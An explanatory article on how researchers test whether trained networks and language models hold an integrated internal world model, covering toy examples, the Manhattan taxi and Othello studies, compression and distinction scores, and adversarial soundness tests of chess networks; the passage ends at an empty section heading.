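# Testing whether a trained AI system has an integrated internal model of its environment

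## What it means for a trained system to have a world model

A world model is an internal representation of the state of an environment that a system uses to produce its outputs. The term comes up most often in arguments about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it applies equally to a small network that plays a board game or gives driving directions. These systems can predict moves, directions or facts very accurately, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone how they do it. A network may represent the board or the streets, or it may have stored many sequences and rules of thumb that usually give the right answer but may fail when, for example, a street closes.

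Researchers test for an integrated world model in several ways. They check whether a system's behaviour over long sequences fits a single environment, ask for its knowledge in reverse or in new combinations, read and edit its internal activity, and train it on new tasks. What passing these tests shows depends on what one means by "world model", and people who argue about whether a system has one often mean different things.

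### Prediction, activations and state

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to reduce the network's errors. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "The capital of France is", it should put most of the probability on "Paris". The same training works on sequences of chess moves or taxi turns.

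After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, change from one input to the next. If the network represents the current position on a board, that representation must be in its activations.

The training objective shapes a system, but knowing the objective is not enough to tell what the system's activations represent. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring from a system's training on token prediction that it does nothing but predict tokens.

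The state of an environment is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. For example, suppose a token starts on the first of five squares in a row. It moves one square left (L) or right (R) and can't go past either end, so L is illegal on square 1 and R is illegal on square 5. A network that is never shown the squares receives strings of legal moves, such as R R L R, and learns to predict which moves can follow.

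Here the state is the square the token is on. The strings R, R R L and R L R all lead to square 2, and the same things can happen after each of them. With an integrated representation, the system would represent square 2 the same way whichever route led there, and it would use that one representation to answer many different questions about the token.

### Three systems that can look alike

Suppose three systems have each learned to say which moves are legal on this line.

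One is a table of every sequence that occurred in training, together with the moves that followed. There are 162 legal sequences of ten moves and 39,366 of twenty, so even in this toy environment there are soon too many sequences for a table to hold.

Another is an end rule, which detects only whether the token is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and allows R, L or both respectively. We assume it receives a correct signal at every step, as if from a sensor at each end of the line.

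The last is a position tracker. It holds a number from 1 to 5, adds one for each R and subtracts one for each L.

| Question | Table | End rule | Position tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which moves are legal after a sequence from training? | Right | Right | Right |
| Which moves are legal after a new sequence? | No entry | Right | Right |
| Is R R legal after R R? After R R R? | Right only where it has an entry | Same answer to both, so one is wrong | Yes, then no |

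In the last row, the token is on square 3 after R R and can move two more squares to the right. After R R R it is on square 4 and cannot. The end rule treats squares 2, 3 and 4 alike, so it cannot distinguish these cases. But it always gives correct answers about single next moves, so no number of additional next-move questions would reveal this flaw, even if they used new sequences, which do reveal the table's flaws.

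Philosophers have long used the table as a warning. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each exchange in a database of all possible ones. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models are not Blockheads. The models memorise some training text word for word, but they also produce text that was not in the training data, and their capacity to memorise is limited. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the sceptical position that models succeed on inputs sufficiently like their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. The end rule is closer to what this position describes than the table is.

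Knowing that a network has room to memorise doesn't help either. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recalls experiments from 2017 in which networks with millions of parameters fitted random labels without error, although networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. Freeborn's criterion is based on compression: a system has picked up a real pattern when it has a description shorter than a list of the cases and can use it to predict much better than chance. The tracker is an extreme example, with a single number in place of the table's 39,366 rows. On his account, most trained networks lie somewhere between rote storage and a compact model, so understanding is a matter of degree.

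### Small-scale models and maps of mazes

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought uses a "small-scale model" of external reality, on which an organism can try out actions before taking them. He defined a model as a physical system that has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, though it need not look like that process. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the tide does at a given place.

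Craik divided the use of a model into three steps. The system translates external events into symbols or internal states, those states interact to produce new ones, and the system turns the result into an action or a prediction about the world. Most of the later tests examine one of these steps. An accurate representation of the world that never affects the output would fail at the third step.

The contrast with stored sequences comes mainly from another psychologist, Edward Tolman, who asked in 1948 what a rat has learned when it runs a maze without mistakes. Tolman thought the rat had built a map, while many of his contemporaries thought it had learned a chain of responses, each triggered by the sights and smells at one point on the route. He also distinguished between narrow and broad maps. A strip map connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path, while a comprehensive map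 covers a wider area and still works when the starting point or the available routes change. If the maze stays the same, both kinds get the rat to the food equally well.

Experimenters let rats learn an indirect route to food, then blocked that route and opened new paths that fanned out in different directions. An animal relying only on learned associations should take a path close to the old one. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), the rats instead favoured a path that pointed towards the food.

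The result is less secure than its fame suggests. In the original set-up, a lamp shone down the last stretch of path to the food. If the lamp was still lit during the test, a rat that merely headed for the light would have made the same choice as a rat with a map. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* notes that textbooks seldom mention the follow-up studies, and some researchers in the 1990s wanted to drop the idea of a cognitive map altogether. Tolman's own conclusion was also qualified. He thought that rats could widen a strip map into a more comprehensive one, though not completely, according to Mapping as Process' *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*. The experiment's design has outlasted the dispute over its result. The experimenter finds a case in which the map and the route lead to different behaviour, then makes sure that nothing simpler than a map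 predicts the same behaviour as the map.

### A definition in terms of activations

Tolman could only watch what his animals did, but researchers studying a neural network can also record every activation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) bases its definition on that access.

They begin with a world, W, which can be anything from a living room to a board game. An observation function, α, turns the world into the network's input. The network turns the input into an output, and one can cut it at some layer into two halves: f₁, which leads from the input to the activations at that layer, and f₂, which leads from those activations to the output. A world model is then a simplified world, M, together with two functions. The function φ₁ maps the real world onto the simplified one. The function g reads the simplified world off the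 activations. The two must agree:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Mapping the world directly to its simplified version must give the same result as going through the observation, the first half of the network and the readout. For a robot vacuum, W is the actual room, the input is a camera picture, and M might be the robot's place on a floor plan. For the five-square line, W is the game so far, α maps the game to its list of moves, and M is the number of the current square.

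Both φ₁ and g must be simple, in a sense fixed beforehand. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, since any function of the activations would yield some "simplified world". A very complicated g might also compute the state itself, so its success would not show that the system had done so. Researchers therefore usually require g to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of activations, and call it a probe when they fit it to data.

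Even so, trivial cases remain, and the authors add conditions to exclude them.

**Learned.** No equally simple function may compute M directly from the input. A tester can easily overlook this condition, as the five-square line shows. If R counts as +1 and L as −1, the token's square is 1 plus the sum of the moves, which is a linear function of the input. Finding the square in a network's activations with a linear probe would therefore not show that the network learned it in training. Changing the rules so that an L on square 1 is legal but leaves the token in place removes this shortcut. The string L R then ends on square 2, but the formula gives 1, and no other linear formula gives the right square for every string.

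The same problem arises on a larger scale with ordinary text. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of much of the world, from social structure to geography. So being able to read the locations of cities off a language model's activations with a linear function doesn't yet prove that the model learned a map.

**Emergent.** No equally simple function may read M from the output either. If a network's whole task is to rate the sentiment of a text, it is no surprise to find sentiment represented just before the output. On the line, a list of legal moves reveals whether the token is at an end, so the end signal is something that the task itself forces into the network. The exact square is different, because the output is the same for squares 2, 3 and 4. (The authors use "emergent" only in this sense. It has nothing to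 do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

The representation must be **causal**, meaning that the second half of the network has to use it. A network could hold the square in one group of activations and compute its answer entirely from another. The paper illustrates the condition with a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The unit does not determine the next character, so the model is causal but incomplete. The square on the line would be a complete model because it fully determines the legal moves.

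A world model can be **local**, meaning that it holds for some situations and not for others. One example is a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in one narrow domain. Its activations reflected the state of that domain, but nobody had evidence that they did anything similar for other text. Li and colleagues suspect that a local model is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

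In practice the equations hold only approximately. If a probe does much better than chance but still makes many errors, the network may be combining a world model with assorted heuristics. The paper accepts this, and takes a network that approximately meets the definition to have a world model that explains part of its behaviour.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition requires a network to represent states, but not to predict how actions change them. A network can satisfy it by representing that the token is on square 3, even if it cannot work out where two moves to the left would take the token. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, a world model is whatever predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Craik's model, which an organism uses to try out alternatives,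 is a world model in this fuller sense.

Other researchers define or test a world model by behaviour, as the study of a network trained on Manhattan taxi rides did. Li and colleagues object that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. The objection is sound for tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to tabulate, but it is weaker for an environment with more sequences than any system could store, because a table could not produce correct behaviour throughout. Defining a world model by a system's internal representations also has a weakness, because a patchy representation may satisfy the definition and still lead to contradictory behaviour.

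Several authors therefore use more than one standard. Millière and Buckner call a representation a world model in a minimal sense if it preserves the structure of the environment and the system's success depends on it. They ask separately whether it is coherent across the whole domain, and whether the system can run it "offline" to compare possible futures. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a weak sense that requires even less, only that one can decode the environment's state from the system's activations. Its strong sense adds coherence, causal use and generalisation to new situations. Two people who agree on all the facts about a network can still disagree about whether it has a world model because they apply different standards.

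### The dispute over language models

Melanie Mitchell begins her account of the dispute in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* with failures of older systems. One network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because malignant lesions in its training data more often had rulers beside them. Another played the video game Breakout well until researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. Both had learned shortcuts that worked on the training data. Mitchell asks whether large language models are different in kind, or have only memorised more text and learned a larger and more detailed set of shortcuts. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

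Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the view that language models form world models. He argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that predicts text accurately enough learns a compressed, usable representation of what the text is about. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah among those who share this view.

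The five-square line shows that prediction can force a system towards the state, as the argument claims. Without sensors, the end rule can't keep its signal up to date, because when the token is between the ends, an R may or may not bring it to the right end. A system that receives only moves and is correct on every sequence must therefore contain something that distinguishes squares 2, 3 and 4. But the argument depends on correctness on every sequence. If the token seldom leaves the first two squares in the training data, a crude guess about the right end adds almost no error, and training does little to improve it. Van Duijn and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the experimental record, that a model recovers the structure of its world to the extent that accurate prediction of its data requires it, and that human writing covers only the parts people found worth describing.

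A middle position has gained ground. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published by Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Ben Levinstein says that language models do build world models, which he describes as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work". These models are partial and operate alongside shallower heuristics. Freeborn takes a similar view of neural networks in general. He calls it fractured understanding, meaning competence spread over locally reliable fragments that no small set of principles unites. He deliberately leaves language models aside, since one would have to ask whether they understand language before asking whether this gives them a grasp of the world. Quanta Magazine is more sceptical and describes today's systems as having "bags of heuristics" in place of world models. How far this differs from Levinstein's view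 depends partly on how large and how consistent a fragment must be to count as a model.

Sceptics have different reasons for doubting that language models have world models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, attributes much of the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training text. Yann LeCun holds that models which generate text token by token lack world models in principle, and proposes a different architecture. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues mainly from the models' failures. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities, and he finds none in language models.

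Chess is Marcus's main example. A system can get through the opening by continuing familiar games, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and the models he discusses start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game a reader sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus concedes one exception, the network trained on the board game Othello, which he calls the only solid result of its kind he has seen.

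The example of the queen and the knight is good evidence against integration, because whatever let ChatGPT state the rule did not govern its play. It is weaker evidence that the model represents nothing of the board, since a partial or error-prone representation would also produce illegal moves. Marcus is right that one cannot point to an explicit database inside a language model, but a definition such as that of Li and colleagues does not require one. A linear function of many activations would satisfy it. His examples come from o3, Grok 3 and their contemporaries, which newer models have since replaced, so they do not show how often current systems fail in this way.

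Mitchell assesses models by which questions they can answer, using a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who illustrates it with the solar system. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell classes the geographical and temporal relations in language models' representations as maps, and the models' ability to track who is doing what in a story as roughly like an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. Li and colleagues say their definition describes a map.

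### What to settle before testing

A tester first has to specify the environment, because no experiment can cover the whole world. A language model that tracks a chessboard may not represent a street plan as well. The tester also has to distinguish the game of chess from the written record of games, because patterns in the record, such as popular openings, can be mistaken for knowledge of the game.

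The next step is to define the states. Two situations are the same state only if exactly the same things can happen from each. On the five-square line, the current square identifies the state. A chess state includes some of the game's history as well as the arrangement of pieces, because the same position occurring three times leads to a draw. A tester who leaves out that history will mark a system wrong for distinguishing two games that are in different states. A tester who treats every history as a separate state makes the opposite mistake, and would expect R and R R L to have different representations although both end on square 2.

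Finally, the tester has to describe the rival explanations the test should exclude in enough detail to predict how the system would behave under each. "Mere memorisation" is too vague for that. A system that uses a table of training sequences should fail on new sequences. One that uses an end rule should get every next move right but fail on questions about anything further along the line, so a test that includes only next moves cannot count against that explanation.

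## Testing whether behaviour fits one consistent environment

The simplest behavioural test gives a network part of a game or a route and checks whether its most probable next move is legal. Researchers used this test on early networks trained on chess and Othello transcripts, and trained networks usually do very well on it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that a high score can mean very little.

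In this variant, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is legal unless its column is full, so the state is the number of disks in each column. A system that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 disks high, more than 99% of the possible states have no full column. Every move is legal in those states, so the system would score almost perfectly on a test of next moves.

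The same thing happens on a long enough line. A system that always allows both L and R is right on only three of the five squares, but on a line of 1,000 squares it would be right on 998.

Vafa and colleagues prove that the next-move test would be enough if a network passed it without a single error. If, after every legal sequence, the network gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one, then the longer sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. (The end rule doesn't contradict this, because it relies on sensors, and the proof covers systems that receive only the moves.) But a tester can't try every sequence, and the Connect-4 system shows that a system can be nearly right about next moves without having nearly the right states.

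### States defined by what can follow

A better test needs a way to get from hidden states to observable behaviour, and the theory of finite automata provides one. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. Illegal moves lead to a reject state with no way out. The five-square line is an automaton with five ordinary states. It starts on square 1, where R leads to square 2 and L leads to the reject state. Othello and a city's street plan are also automata, with far more states.

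John Myhill and Anil Nerode published the key theorem in the late 1950s. It treats two sequences as equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. It shows that the smallest automaton for an environment has exactly one state for each group of equivalent sequences. Two sequences therefore lead to different states exactly when at least one continuation is legal after only one of them.

On the line, R R and R R R L both lead to square 3, so exactly the same continuations must be legal after both. R leads to square 2. Squares 2 and 3 both allow L and R, so no single move distinguishes them, but L L does. It is legal from square 3, where it takes the token to square 1, but illegal from square 2 because the second L would take the token off the end.

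Separating two states can take much longer continuations than this. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long, and other continuations separate them only at the 30th move.

The interior is the set of continuations that are legal from both states. The boundary is the set of continuations that are legal from one state but first become illegal from the other at the last move. For continuations of up to four moves, the boundary for square 3 against square 2 contains L L, L R L L and R L L L. It doesn't contain L L R, because that sequence already becomes illegal from square 2 at the second move.

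### Compression and distinction

The test compares the real boundary with the one implied by the network's behaviour. Let D(q₁, q₂) be the set of all continuations that are legal from state q₁ but not from q₂, and let B(q₁, q₂) be the boundary within it. The tester picks a sequence s₁ that leads to q₁ and a sequence s₂ that leads to q₂. D\*(s₁, s₂) is then the set of continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and B\*(s₁, s₂) is the boundary within that set. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set,

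recall = |B ∩ D\*| / |B|

precision = |B\* ∩ D| / |B\*|

Recall is the share of real differences between the two states that show up in the network's behaviour. Precision is the share of differences in its behaviour that match real differences between the states.

Vafa and colleagues use precision and recall for two kinds of score. The **compression** score compares sequences that lead to the same state. There are no real differences between these sequences, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the network treats them alike and 0 if it treats even one continuation differently. The **distinction** scores compare sequences that lead to different states, and both precision and recall apply.

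A system might place the token correctly after R and after R R, but place it on square 4 instead of square 3 after R R R L. It still gets the legal next moves right, because squares 3 and 4 both allow L and R. Its compression score for R R and R R R L is 0, because it accepts two more moves to the right after R R but rejects them after R R R L.

Its distinction scores look better. The sequences R R R L and R really lead to squares 3 and 2. The system accepts L L, L R L L and R L L L after R R R L and rejects all three after R, so its recall and precision are both 1. With the pair in the opposite order, the only real boundary continuation of up to four moves is R R R, and the system finds it. But the system also treats R R as a difference between the two sequences, although R R is legal from both squares. The other continuations in its boundary are also legal from both squares, so recall is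 1 and precision is 0.

A tester needs both scores because a system can easily do well on just one. A system that accepts everything has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0. A system that treats every sequence as a separate case may distinguish states well, but it has no compression.

Real networks give every token some probability, so the tester has to choose a threshold below which a token counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues set it at 1%. They also can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they generate 30 continuations after one sequence and check whether the network also accepts them after the other. More samples could only reveal more disagreements, so the published compression scores are, if anything, too high.

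### Networks trained on Manhattan routes

Their main experiment uses taxi rides from early 2014 and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The records contain only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves. Each training sequence has an origin and a destination, then a list of directions such as north or southeast, then an end marker.

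They made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, and 91 million random walks through the streets. For the noisy paths, they altered the street lengths at random in 50 different ways, as traffic might. They trained networks of GPT-2's design on each set, and kept one with 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and one with 1.5 billion for each of the other sets.

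The networks were excellent route planners. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe trained to identify the current intersection from the last layer's activations was right at least 91% of the time.

The compression and distinction scores were much lower. A state here consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

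| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network resembles the system that misplaced the token after R R R L. It distinguishes different states almost without error, but for half the states it treats two routes to the same place differently. This failure appears only in longer continuations. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the network's compression score was 100%.

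To make the inconsistency visible, they drew the map that each network's routes imply. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. An algorithm then fitted streets to these routes, starting from the real intersections and using real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that does not exist, the algorithm added the false street that fitted as many of the remaining directions as possible. Even so, the random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

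Even a network with a perfect map would produce some false streets if it sometimes gave the wrong direction. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, with errors as frequent as the network's. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was, which counts against the idea that the network has the right map and only makes occasional errors. But this control may not match what happens after an error. A corrupted route continues along real streets after the wrong label, while a network that has made an impossible turn may go on to give directions that fit no place.

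### Detours

Vafa and colleagues tested the networks with detours, much as Tolman's experimenters blocked a rat's usual route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let the network continue. The replacement was either random or "adversarial", meaning the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. They always left a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes, with random detours before the slash and adversarial ones after it.

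| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of the routes would contain one, because the shortest paths average a little under 40 turns. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, from 99% to 69%, so a single unexpected turn seems to have been enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. In Tolman's terms, the shortest-path network has something close to a strip map.

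The random-walk network is harder to classify. It recovered from detours that replaced half its turns, although its compression score was only 0.50. Its near-perfect distinction scores fit this robustness better. Vafa and colleagues correctly point out that the network with the best scores also handled detours best, but three networks are too few to show which score matters.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) later tried to improve on the shortest-path network by training networks to predict up to eight turns ahead, with a penalty that keeps the internal predictions close to the activations that the real route produces. Probe accuracy rose from 0.926 to 0.967, and the activations for two routes to the same state became more alike. Behaviour changed much less. Compression rose from 0.108 to at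 most 0.143, the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 0.692 to 0.733, and distinction precision fell. A network's activations can therefore become more map-like without its behaviour becoming much more consistent.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing networks that predict moves in Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had similar results on the next-move test and the probe, but very different results on the new measures. The synthetic-game network scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

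Detours had the same effect as in Manhattan. When 10% of its moves were replaced with random ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games legally, while the other network completed 97%. Marcus argues that networks fail to form world models, but he makes an exception for Othello. On this evidence, the exception holds for only one of the two Othello networks, although both have the same design. The results also show that a network can pass these tests, so the low scores in Manhattan do not mean that the standard is impossible to meet.

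To test language models, the researchers used a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. The model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. If two different lists of statements leave the same arrangements possible, the model should give the same verdict on any further statement after either list.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Across the eight models, compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 (70B) to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). (The 0.53 is from the paper's table, although its text gives a maximum below 40%.) No model had a distinction recall above 0.57.

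The scoring is strict, however. The researchers tried five further statements for each state and counted a single disagreement as failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would give matching verdicts for the two lists on all five only about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. So the result shows that these models reasoned unreliably about what remained possible, but not that they treated the two lists as unrelated.

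### Newer language models

The models in the seating experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Nobody appears to have published compression or distinction scores for the language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent test is *Grid-Bench* (2026), in which a model receives the complete initial state of a discrete world, then a list of events, and must produce the complete resulting state.

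With no events, all six models in *Grid-Bench* returned the initial state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol was exactly right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. A model with a state representation could also show a fall this steep. If each event had an independent 3% chance of spoiling the result, about 14% of the answers would still be right after 64 events. But the errors do not simply accumulate, because every model was sometimes right about a later point in a history after being wrong about an earlier one. This suggests that the models worked out the state afresh for each question, with uneven success.

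Chess tests of language models need careful interpretation because the prompt often contains information the model would otherwise have to work out by tracking the board. In *Game Arena* (2026), the model receives the current position and the list of moves so far at every turn. A legal move therefore shows that it can apply the rules to a given position, but not that it can work out the position from the moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025) makes the legal moves available because models could not yet play consistently without them.

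In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1 played legally 97% to 98% of the time when the prompt listed the legal moves, and 68% to 75% of the time when it did not. In blindfold play, DeepSeek-R1 reconstructed the board correctly in 5% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking in 1%. These models are no longer recent. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) turns the reconstruction task into a benchmark of ten million games, where the model must give the exact board rather than just a legal move.

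### Forcing an illegal move

Compression and distinction scores are averages over sampled states. One can also go looking for a failure. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, test whether a network is **sound**. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) the move that the network actually chooses. The network is sound if

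m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s after which a legal move remains. A single counterexample proves that it is not.

Soundness was chosen because it demands less than full recovery of the environment. The network need not be able to produce every legal move. A 1967 theoretical result rules out learning a language exactly from sample sequences alone, even when a finite automaton can describe it, but learning to produce only legal sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions. The test also needs no probability threshold, and it works for environments that no finite automaton can describe.

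But a system can be sound without representing the state. On the five-square line, a system could start with R and then always reverse the last move. L is legal after an R because the token can't be on square 1, and R is legal after an L because the token can't be on square 5. The system therefore never makes an illegal move, whatever sequence it is given, even though it keeps no record of the token's square. For this reason, testing soundness is more useful for detecting a bad model than for confirming a good one.

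Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained games of random legal moves, and three contained games played by people or chess engines. The networks were trained to predict either the next token or the full set of legal options, in each case with or without the extra task of reporting the board. On ordinary unseen games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal predictions 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

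In the test, an attacker plays White and makes only legal moves, and the network replies as Black. Each game begins with ten moves from a game in the training data. The attacker wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The table gives the attacker's success rate for five ways of choosing White's moves, against networks trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games or on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. In the last column, the network trained on human games continues from 60 random legal moves, 30 for each side.

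| How the attacker chooses among legal moves | Random games | Human games | Human games, unfamiliar opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that makes some illegal reply most probable | 0.97 | about 0.39 | 0.86 |
| The move that makes a probe of the board most inaccurate | 0.54 | about 0.06 | 0.25 |
| The move the network rates least probable | 0.52 | about 0.07 | 0.37 |
| A random move | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
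| The move the network rates most probable | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The attacker that looked one move ahead for a probable illegal reply was always the most effective, and it won at least 97% of its games against every network trained on random games. Choosing the least probable move, the "adversarial" detour of Vafa and colleagues, did no better than playing at random. A network that passes a test that uses such detours may therefore still have many errors that a better search would find. The attack that used the board probe was also weak, which suggests that the networks' moves depend little on what the probe reads.

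The network trained on human games looked fairly robust until games began with random moves. Balogh and Jelasity think it keeps steering the game towards familiar positions, because it has learned to play good moves as well as legal ones. The strongest attacker won 67% of its games after 20 random opening moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The rules of chess are the same in all these positions, so a network that had learned them in general form should not get so much worse.

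Some of the failure rates look worse than they are because they count wrongly declaring the game over as a failure. That is a real mistake about the rules, but a different one from moving a piece that isn't there. Against the network trained on ten million random games, the strongest attacker caused a wrong declaration in about 50% of games and an illegal move in 45%.

Game length also affected the results. The training data contain no game longer than 150 moves, counting both sides, and many networks broke down abruptly just past that point. Those that had learned to predict all the legal options lasted much longer than the others, but they too failed just after move 150. This could mean that they do not represent the board independently of the move number. It may also have little to do with chess, because the GPT-2 design gives each place in a sequence its own learned code, and training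 never covered the later codes. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes place in the sequence differently. Some of these could still make legal moves after move 150, but all 24 were unsound, and most of their errors came before that point.

### How the choice of test affects the verdict

The probability threshold matters more than the headline results suggest. For the random-walk network in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues tried four values:

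| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold, because none gives three perfect scores. That is correct, but the map looks much closer to consistent at 0.01% than at the 1% they use for their main results. The evidence of incoherence is clearer for the networks trained on shortest paths, whose distinction recall stays below 0.35 at all four thresholds.

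Part of the difficulty is that a threshold turns a small difference into a complete disagreement. If the threshold is 1% and a network gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another, the turn counts as accepted after the first route and rejected after the second. In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, Laufer and Kleinberg instead propose measuring how far a network's probabilities diverge after two sequences. They require the divergence to be small when the sequences lead to the same state and large enough when they lead to different states.

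Measuring soundness doesn't require the threshold, but the result depends on how the network picks its moves. In the chess results above, the networks always chose the most probable token. When they instead sampled from the four most probable tokens, the strongest attacker's success rate against the network trained on human games rose from about 39% to 65%.

Training data affects the scores regardless of whether the network tracks the state. An expert chess player avoids bad moves just as reliably as illegal ones, so next-token training on expert games does little to teach a network the difference. A network that tracked the board perfectly might still give a terrible but legal move almost no probability, which would lower its recall. A network trained on shortest paths might lose recall on inefficient turns for the same reason.

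A predictor with a correct map can also get an imperfect compression score. In the noisy taxi data, the turns taken so far are evidence about which streets have traffic, so even an ideal predictor would predict different turns after two routes to the same intersection. This problem doesn't arise with the random walks, where the route to an intersection carries no information about the next turn, given the destination and the number of moves made.

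Random data removes these complications and covers many more situations, which helps explain why networks trained on it score best in Manhattan and Othello. But it doesn't guarantee success. In chess, at least from familiar openings, most attacks were more successful against the networks trained on random games than against those trained by next-token prediction on the large collections of real games.

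Average and worst-case tests can also give opposite impressions of the same network. The network trained on Lichess games predicts a legal move 99.85% of the time. An average game in its training data has 70 moves, so if errors were independent, about one game in ten would contain an illegal prediction. When Balogh and Jelasity let this network play both sides after a familiar opening, it broke the rules in 43% of games, even without an attacker. The single-move average is appropriate for judging one prediction from an ordinary position, but it greatly overstates the network's reliability over whole games or against an opponent looking for errors.

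### A missing model or an imperfect one

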